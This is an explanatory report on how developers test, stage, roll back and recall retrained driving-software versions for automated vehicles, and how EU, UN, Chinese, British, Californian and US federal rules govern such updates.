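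However, the active version still decides where the car goes, so the trial cannot show how the new version's errors would build up. For example, when Zhu and colleagues conventionally retrained a planner they adapted for Toyota, its score on recorded drives rose from 0.698 to 0.809. But when it controlled a car in 90 generated four-second scenes, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1%, and at-fault collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. Half of the scenes were chosen because the original planner had failed in them.

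The cause was that the retrained planner started each plan about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was already going. In a silent trial, the old version would keep the speed under control, so each error would look harmless. In the generated scenes, the planner made a new plan every 0.53 seconds, and seven such errors in a row could add almost 5 m/s.

Zhu and colleagues solved this by replaying the recorded images but letting the car's speed and position follow the planner's choices. Each run took 0.9 seconds of computing, compared with 17 seconds when a model generated new images. Training this way raised the success rate to 95.2% and cut collisions to 1.9%. The method works only for a few seconds, while the car stays close to its recorded route. A developer could also use it to test silent-trial recordings.

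A silent trial also needs a computer with room for both versions, which may rule out the oldest cars in a fleet.

### Staged release and stopping rules

After the silent trial, the developer lets the new version drive a few vehicles. Quartz reported that Tesla gave version 14.3 of FSD (Supervised) to employees first and planned to release it next to cars with its newer computer.

Suppose a new version has a flaw that appears once per 200,000 miles, and each car drives 100 miles a day. A hundred cars cover 140,000 miles in 14 days, so the expected number of appearances is 0.7. The chance of seeing at least one is

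1 − e^(−0.7) ≈ 50%

| Cars | Days | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 500 | 14 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 2 | 86% |

Two weeks without problems in 100 cars is therefore weak evidence, and expanding directly to 4,000 cars would be risky. An intermediate stage of 500 cars would probably reveal the flaw.

The cars drive an average of 200,000 miles in total before the flaw first appears, regardless of how many share the driving. Staging the release helps because fewer cars are on the road while the developer works out what happened. If that takes three days, a fleet of 4,000 cars would encounter the flaw about six more times on average, and a group of 500 less than once.

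Staging is much less effective at catching flaws that have a shared trigger. The map-update flaw has the same average rate of one failure per 200,000 miles, but a 14-day trial has only a 0.7% chance of including the day it appears, and adding cars does not raise that chance. The developer has to create the trigger deliberately, for example by sending map updates, restarting computers and choosing trial cities with different weather.

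A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will halt the release. For a serious event, such as driving through a red light, one confirmed case may be enough. Common events need a threshold. If the old version brakes hard without cause once per 10,000 miles, 100 cars should record about 14 such events in a fortnight. A rule that halts the release at 22 events would stop a version with the same rate about 3% of the time and a version with twice the rate about 89% of the time, but it would stop a version with a 25% higher rate only about 17% of the time.

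Some cars should keep running the old version in the same places and weeks as the new one, because a wet fortnight could raise the count for both versions. Staff should also set the dates for comparing the numbers in advance, since checking every day makes it more likely that random variation will trigger the rule.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as still conceptual and reports on a European project that is designing a monitoring system.

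### Tesla's withdrawal of version 10.3

Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its driver-assistance software to customers in its early-access programme. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. The Drive's *Tesla Pulls FSD Beta Update, Issues Quick Fix After Harsh Driver Feedback* described a near miss between a Tesla and another car. The Tesla's owner said Autopilot was off at the time.

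NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) contains Tesla's explanation of the braking fault. The car's computer had two chips, one of which slept in some standby modes. After the car woke up, the chips could lose communication with each other under the new software. The video-processing networks then ran less consistently and sometimes calculated negative speeds for other vehicles, which could set off the emergency brakes.

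Many cars shared this trigger because their owners leave them in standby overnight. If only 1% of cars had shown the fault each morning, a group of 100 would have had a 63% chance of revealing it on the first day. Testing the driving network in a simulator would probably have missed it, because the fault was in how the chips worked together. NDTV (2021) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration in all conditions. That limit is a reason to start with a small group that includes every configuration. The recall covered 11,704 cars.

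Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix, which they began sending out on Monday morning. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

Tesla used its records of software releases to identify the cars, because they had been built over more than four years and build dates could not distinguish them. By 29 October, all but 17 cars had the correction. A later version of the NHTSA filing lists the software version as the recalled component. For a learned controller, the record should also include the computer, calibration and map version, since any of these can change how a controller with the same parameters drives.

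### Newer cases

Tesla reportedly paused another update, 2026.8.6, in April 2026. TeslaMagz's *Tesla puts 2026.8.6 on hold due to HW3 bugs* reported that owners of cars with the older HW3 computer said their cars drifted within the lane on straight roads. Fleet trackers estimated that the update was already on about a fifth of Tesla's cars. The evidence comes from owners and an enthusiast site, but if it is right, Tesla paused the update only after many cars had it.

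Two months later, Tesla began releasing FSD v14 Lite to HW3 cars. It made this version by distillation, in which a smaller network learns to reproduce a larger one's behaviour. Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 'Lite' rollout to HW3 cars* reported that early-access customers received it first. After the wide release on 21 July, owners reported that their computers were overheating and shutting off the driving assistance, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* (2026). Some said their computers had failed completely.

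Tesla has not confirmed that the software was responsible. These computers have long had overheating problems, often caused by the cooling system, and the release came in midsummer. Tesla could test the link by comparing updated cars with cars of the same age, in the same climate, that still run the old version. The case shows why a copy needs testing on worn hardware even if its driving decisions are good.

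A fix may also need a separate release for each model. In April 2026, the Arabic-language news site El Balad reported that General Motors had paused a software fix for unwanted braking on some 2026 models with Super Cruise driver assistance, but was still repairing older models.

### When rollback is unsafe

Rollback means reinstalling an earlier version. It is safer only if the old version's flaws do less harm than the new one's. Suppose the new version brakes without cause once per 50,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of these events injures somebody, which works out to one injury per 50 million miles. If the old version has a flaw that appears once per 500,000 miles but injures somebody one time in 50, it causes one injury per 25 million miles. Rolling back would double the number of injuries, even though it would cut the number of failures by 90%.

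Switching off the faulty function involves a similar choice. When Tesla disabled automatic emergency braking in October 2021, the affected cars no longer braked without cause, but they also wouldn't brake automatically in a real emergency. That was probably reasonable for a day or two in cars with attentive drivers, but a driverless car could not safely carry passengers without emergency braking.

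The old controller may also no longer work with the software around it. In the Toyota experiments, changing only the timing of the detector's memory roughly doubled its score, with the same parameters. A developer that restores an old network but keeps the new camera software, maps or safety layer creates a combination that nobody has tested. The developer should store each release as a complete set and test rolling back to it before releasing the new version.

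Drivers also have to adjust. In July 2026, *Tesla Update 2026.20.200.1*, a blog post by the accessory seller Basenor, reported that an update apparently sent by mistake was returning cars from version 14.3.4 to 14.2.2.5. A driver who does not notice such a change may rely on abilities the older version lacks.

A driverless car should change software versions only when it is parked. A fleet should change versions in groups, because thousands of cars leaving service together could strand passengers and block roads. If a fault makes it dangerous to drive to a depot, the cars need a tested way to stop somewhere safe before they change versions.

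Sometimes a developer can limit the harm without restoring the previous version. In 2023, Tesla stopped giving its FSD Beta software to new drivers until a correction was ready, according to Teslarati's *Tesla pauses FSD Beta rollout to new owners amid NHTSA "recall"*. The pause kept the problem from spreading to more cars but didn't fix it in cars that already had the software. If the old and new versions are both unsafe in the same situation, the developer has to keep the cars out of that situation, as Waymo did when it withdrew from freeways.

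## What the law requires when approved driving software changes

Suppose a robotaxi company has retrained its controller to wait longer for oncoming vans. The new version has passed the company's release tests, and engineers want to install it in the first 100 of 4,000 cars. US federal law allows this. In a country that requires approval, the company must first work out whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the cars keep the old version until the authority agrees to the change.

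### Approval and self-certification

Europe and Japan use type approval. The manufacturer gives a government authority documents and a sample vehicle. The authority, or a testing organisation that works for it, checks them against the regulation and issues a certificate that covers every vehicle of that type. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's certificates.

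American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and sell them without government approval, though NHTSA can test them later. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade body, points out that these standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can tell whether their vehicles comply. No standard yet covers the driving decisions of automated driving systems (ADS). NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work on one in March.

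The van controller therefore does not have to pass a federal driving test. The law forbids a manufacturer from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires, so the update could not legally switch off stability control, for example. But the company alone judges whether the vehicle turns left at the right moment, and if the company judges badly, the government's main remedy is a recall.

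### How Regulation 156 tracks an update

UN Regulation 156, from 2021, covers every kind of software update, from a new radio menu to a new driving network. An authority audits how a company manages its updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The company must record which software each vehicle runs, check that an update is compatible with the vehicle, and protect the update from tampering. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or reach a safe state.

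The software in an approved system also has an identification number. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) defines the EU's version, which represents the software that contributes to the ADS's approved characteristics. An inspector can read the number from the car and find the approval it belongs to.

For the van controller, the company's engineers would list the approved systems the update affects and ask whether it changes anything the authority relied on. If they conclude it does not, they record their reasons and install it. If it does, the company applies to extend the approval, and the authority decides whether to repeat any tests. Once the authority grants the extension, the software gets a new identification number and the release can begin.

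The company is the first to judge whether an update requires a change to the approval, and this is hard to judge for a neural network. The size of the update is a poor guide, because training a few small added modules made one planner drive much worse in experiments by Li and colleagues. An average test score can also mislead, because it hides changes in individual scenes. A company that used either measure could classify a dangerous update as minor in good faith. It would do better to count the scenes in which the old and new versions behave differently, and to treat any new failure that endangers a person as requiring a change to the approval.

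### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted two matching sets of rules for ADS. Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval under the 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) comes under a separate 1998 agreement, which also includes the United States and China. Both voted for GTR 26.

Neither vote immediately changed what companies must do. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of a global regulation into its own law, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. GTR 26 will not bind American companies unless NHTSA turns it into a US rule.

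Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries object. A country can still opt out of applying it.

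Both sets of rules depend mostly on the manufacturer's own evidence. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global regulation sets no single performance figure. The table lists the main duties and how each would probably apply to the van controller.

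| Subject | What the manufacturer has to do | For the van controller |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Run an audited system that covers the whole life of the ADS | Show that the retraining followed the audited process |
| Test environments | Show that simulators, tracks and road tests give credible results | Show that the simulated vans behave enough like real ones |
| Safety case | Show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk | Replace evidence that came from the old network |
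| Monitoring | Track performance on the road and report it | Look for new hesitation at other junctions |
| Data storage | Record safety-relevant data in the vehicle | Keep a record of what happened before any collision |

The ADS also has to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance's comments describe the January 2026 draft of GTR 26 in more detail. The draft required that the driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions" and that the ADS obey local traffic rules. The safety case had to set out claims, arguments and evidence, and it had to be independently reviewed, though the draft did not specify whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer. The rules on simulators also covered the qualifications of the people who run them. After assessing the safety case, an authority could run its own confirmatory tests.

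According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the last edits to Regulation 185 before adoption mostly changed numbering and wording, but they also changed some requirements on fallback behaviour and data recording.

Companies and authorities will have to start applying Regulation 185 without settled guidance. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that WP.29 may adopt its official guide to both sets of rules in March 2027, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect. According to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials have found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment, and vice versa.

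One of the British proposals would let an authority approve an ADS as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. The authority could then avoid repeating the whole assessment for each vehicle model, which would matter to any company that sells the same ADS for several vehicles. The proposal would still require some validation in the vehicle itself. That seems necessary, because controllers drove badly in simulation when researchers copied them to vehicles with a different mass or different cameras.

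### The paragraph on validating updates

The British government had a large part in drafting the provisions on updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a British proposal from September 2025 for an annex on software updates, and a set of draft provisions from October. On 28 November, Britain proposed deleting a paragraph on "software update validations". The list doesn't include the reason or the outcome. Britain may have thought the paragraph duplicated Regulation 156, or that it would require too much testing for small updates.

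The drafting group did not settle which updates need a new assessment. GlobalAutoRegs reported in May that the group's list of work for the next phase includes "system updates and thresholds". The successor group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. For the first two years of Regulation 185, companies and authorities may therefore have to decide for themselves which updates need a new assessment, and different authorities may decide differently.

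### Whether each learned version needs approval

Governments and industry have debated this at the UN since at least 2021. Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) argued that AI is software, and therefore a design feature that regulators should not regulate. Russia's delegate also said that nobody could verify the performance of an AI system. CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, disagreed, citing statistical methods and black-box testing, in which a tester examines what the system does without looking at how it works inside.

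By September 2022, the working party thought that a new version of AI software needed approval under Regulation 156 before deployment if the software was relevant to the vehicle's type approval. UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that OICA, the international body for vehicle manufacturers, supported this. So the carmakers accepted prior approval for such software, at least in countries that already had type approval.

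FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, went further and preferred narrow AI and supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It called this position conservative. Taken literally, that preference would exclude reinforcement learning, even if the developer freezes and tests the controller before release. It is hard to see why the training method should matter so much if the authority can examine the finished version.

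Governments were less united. The American delegate questioned whether AI needed regulating at all. France wanted to be able to check that these systems work properly, Germany wanted agreed definitions first, and Britain raised the risk of discrimination. A representative of the UN's International Telecommunication Union said developers would have to freeze and test AI software before deploying it.

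UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which WP.29 adopted as a compromise in June 2024, recommends that updates to AI functions not "significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes. The document began as a draft resolution, but the working party downgraded it to guidance because the ideas were not yet mature. Even then, Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse it. How large a change must be to count as significant remains unsettled.

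A newer draft from the UN's AI group is stricter. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, retraining always produces a new system version, which needs fresh validation, verification and assessment, followed by a controlled update under Regulation 156. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed instead that authorities audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and model changes, and then not have to re-approve model updates. Both are still proposals.

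Japan raised a related problem the same month. When a single network does everything from perception to decisions, investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. This also complicates approval, because an authority cannot limit its review to the part of the network that changed. Japan proposed listing the issues before considering new rules, so any special requirements for these networks are probably years away.

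### Learning in individual vehicles

In 2021, CLEPA also asked how regulators should treat continuous learning in a single vehicle rather than a whole fleet. If 4,000 cars each adjusted their own controllers every night, they would produce 28,000 new versions a week, all under the identification number of a version that none of the cars still ran. No authority could assess these versions, and testing one car would reveal little about the others.

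The AI group's draft addresses this by stating that regulated safety systems do not learn through incremental training in the field. There is therefore no practical way to get type approval for online learning of driving behaviour. A car could presumably still collect data, or train a second copy of the controller that does not drive, because neither changes the approved behaviour.

No US federal standard rules out online learning, but it would make recalls much harder. When Tesla withdrew version 10.3, it identified the affected cars from its records of software releases. If each car had learned different things, no version number would identify the defective ones, and the company might have to recall every car.

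### Recall after release

A recall is a formal declaration that vehicles have a safety defect or fail to meet a standard. Once a manufacturer decides that a defect exists, it has five working days to report it to NHTSA. It then has to notify owners and fix the problem free of charge. For software, the fix is often an update sent over a mobile network. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and order a recall if the manufacturer refuses to issue one.

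NHTSA does not have to approve a fix before the company installs it. Waymo finished installing its first school-bus update two weeks before it formally decided to issue a recall, and NHTSA opened its inquiry into the remedy about a year later. These rules let Waymo act quickly but left it to judge its own repair for most of that time.

To find defects, NHTSA relies heavily on an order that makes companies report certain crashes. From June to the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADS and 787 involving driver-assistance systems. Its follow-up contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. But the order does not require companies to report incidents without a crash, such as a robotaxi passing a school bus or entering a closed lane without hitting anything.

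The UN rules could have a similar gap. Under the January draft, an event was reportable if it involved an injury that needed medical attention or damage that required a tow truck. The Alliance considers both criteria too broad, since a passenger might need only a bandage and a minor sensor fault can leave a robotaxi undrivable. But neither would cover a car that drove past a school bus's stop arm without hitting anyone.

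The European Commission has studied earlier warning signs. Its researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of human drivers. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, they could identify the crash about 88% of the time from the distance to the vehicle ahead and about 83% of the time from the time to collision, compared with 50% by guessing. These measures could warn an authority that a new version follows other cars too closely. To learn that it ignores stop arms, the authority would also need companies to report traffic violations.

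### Five legal systems compared

The table shows how the EU, China, Britain, California and the US federal government would each treat the van controller.

| Place | Who decides | When | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A national approval authority | Before release, if the change affects the approval | The manufacturer's safety documents and test results |
| China | The industry ministry | Before release | Compliance with national standards |
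| Britain | An approval authority and the transport secretary | Before first use, with powers to intervene later | Type approval and a test of safe, lawful self-driving |
| California | The DMV | Before service starts or expands, with powers to intervene later | The permit application and the operator's record |
| US federal law | The manufacturer, then NHTSA | Mostly after release | Crash reports, complaints and investigations |

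In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. National authorities or their testing organisations assess the vehicle, and each country may still regulate how such vehicles operate on its roads. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. An update could therefore make the car more dangerous than it was with the previous version of the ADS without creating an unreasonable risk under this definition.

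*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved, and added safety requirements and test scenarios. Starting with valet parking is sensible because a controller that fails at walking pace in a car park usually does little harm.

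China's new standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. It is based on the draft of GTR 26 but has more detailed requirements. For example, it specifies whether a driverless vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe a failure is. A tester can check this directly after each update.

China also controls remote updates more tightly than the other four. Since 2021, its industry ministry has barred manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions remotely without approval. A remote update to the van controller would therefore need approval even if the company considered the change minor. A separate national standard on software updates, similar to Regulation 156, took effect in January 2026.

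Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle, in addition to type approval, if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person watching the road. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A named company remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government must monitor performance and can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

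In California, a company needs a permit from the DMV before it can offer a driverless service, and the permit specifies where and in what conditions the cars may drive. The company needs the DMV's agreement to extend the service to new conditions, but generally not to release a routine software update. It could therefore install the van controller without asking the DMV, but the DMV could restrict its cars afterwards, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

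California's power to do this may not last. Holland & Knight (2026) quote a letter in which US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for a voluntary federal pilot programme that would override state laws. He also wanted mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that Congress has not settled how far federal law should displace state and local rules. In the freeway case, the state regulator ordered the cars off the road, so a federal law that removed that power would need to give NHTSA an equally fast one.

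US federal policy on prior review is mixed. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But companies still need an exemption before they can sell or deploy vehicles that do not meet every safety standard, such as some without a steering wheel. NHTSA now attaches operating conditions to these exemptions, which it can change as the technology develops or problems appear. The exemption is a form of prior approval, but it covers where and how the vehicles operate rather than each software version.

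NHTSA is also rewriting its 2017 guidance, which will remain voluntary. The agency's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* sets out a plan to publish draft chapters one at a time and combine them after public comment. The docket opened on 31 July 2026 and is due to stay open for a year. Possible topics include safety cases, remote assistance and "post-deployment enhancement", which could cover retrained controllers.

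### The dispute over prior approval

Waymo's August 2025 release shows why an outside check could help. Waymo released it after its own review, and the fault remained in vehicles on the road for 89 days, until the company finished installing the first fix. A company that has spent months on a new version has reasons to believe it is good. An authority could at least make the company explain what changed and show that the new version had not become worse in other respects.

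But it is unclear whether a reviewer would have found the fault, because they would have needed to ask about stopped school buses when checking the safety case. The Alliance argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that GTR 26 requires. If that is true, approval could delay updates and still miss their flaws.

The Alliance also objects that the January draft set no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. It warns that heavy documentation could freeze designs and slow the frequent updates that improve safety. It adds that there is no agreed way to measure the standard of a competent and careful driver. Carmakers would save money if NHTSA accepted these arguments, but the last one is hard to dispute, since NHTSA has acknowledged that the methods for measuring ADS performance do not yet exist. The Alliance still supported adopting GTR 26, but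 it wants NHTSA to check safety cases through audits and concentrate on monitoring after release.

A simple calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Let q be the chance that a retrained version is worse than the old one, and s the chance that a reviewer would notice. A bad version causes b extra injuries a day and stays on the road for T days. A good version prevents g injuries a day, and the review takes D days. Review then reduces injuries if

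q · s · b · T > (1 − q) · g · D

Suppose one version in ten is bad, a reviewer catches half of the bad versions, and a bad version that isn't caught stays in use for 89 days, as Waymo's did. If a bad version does as much harm each day as a good one prevents, the review must take less than about five days to prevent more harm than it causes. If a bad version does ten times as much harm as a good one prevents, the review can take about seven weeks. Nobody has good figures for most of these quantities, and s is probably the most uncertain.

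Releasing a new version to a few cars first weakens the case for review, but only for flaws that someone notices at that stage. A new tendency to pass stopped school buses might go unnoticed with so few cars running the software.

The company can also make waiting safer by having its cars avoid the junctions where they pull out too late. The old version's flaw then does little harm during the review, and g falls towards zero. An approval system should let a company impose such a restriction immediately, and return to an older approved version without a new assessment if that version is safer.

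Prior approval is therefore easiest to justify for large changes that are seldom urgent, such as a new vehicle model or a first move onto freeways. A narrow fix for a known danger should get a much faster decision, or go ahead and be checked by the authority afterwards. The Dutch proposal would go furthest in this direction, but auditing a company's process does not show that a particular version is safe. If authorities stop re-approving model updates, they should at least require the company to submit, with each update, a comparison of the old and new versions that includes every scene where the new version did worse.
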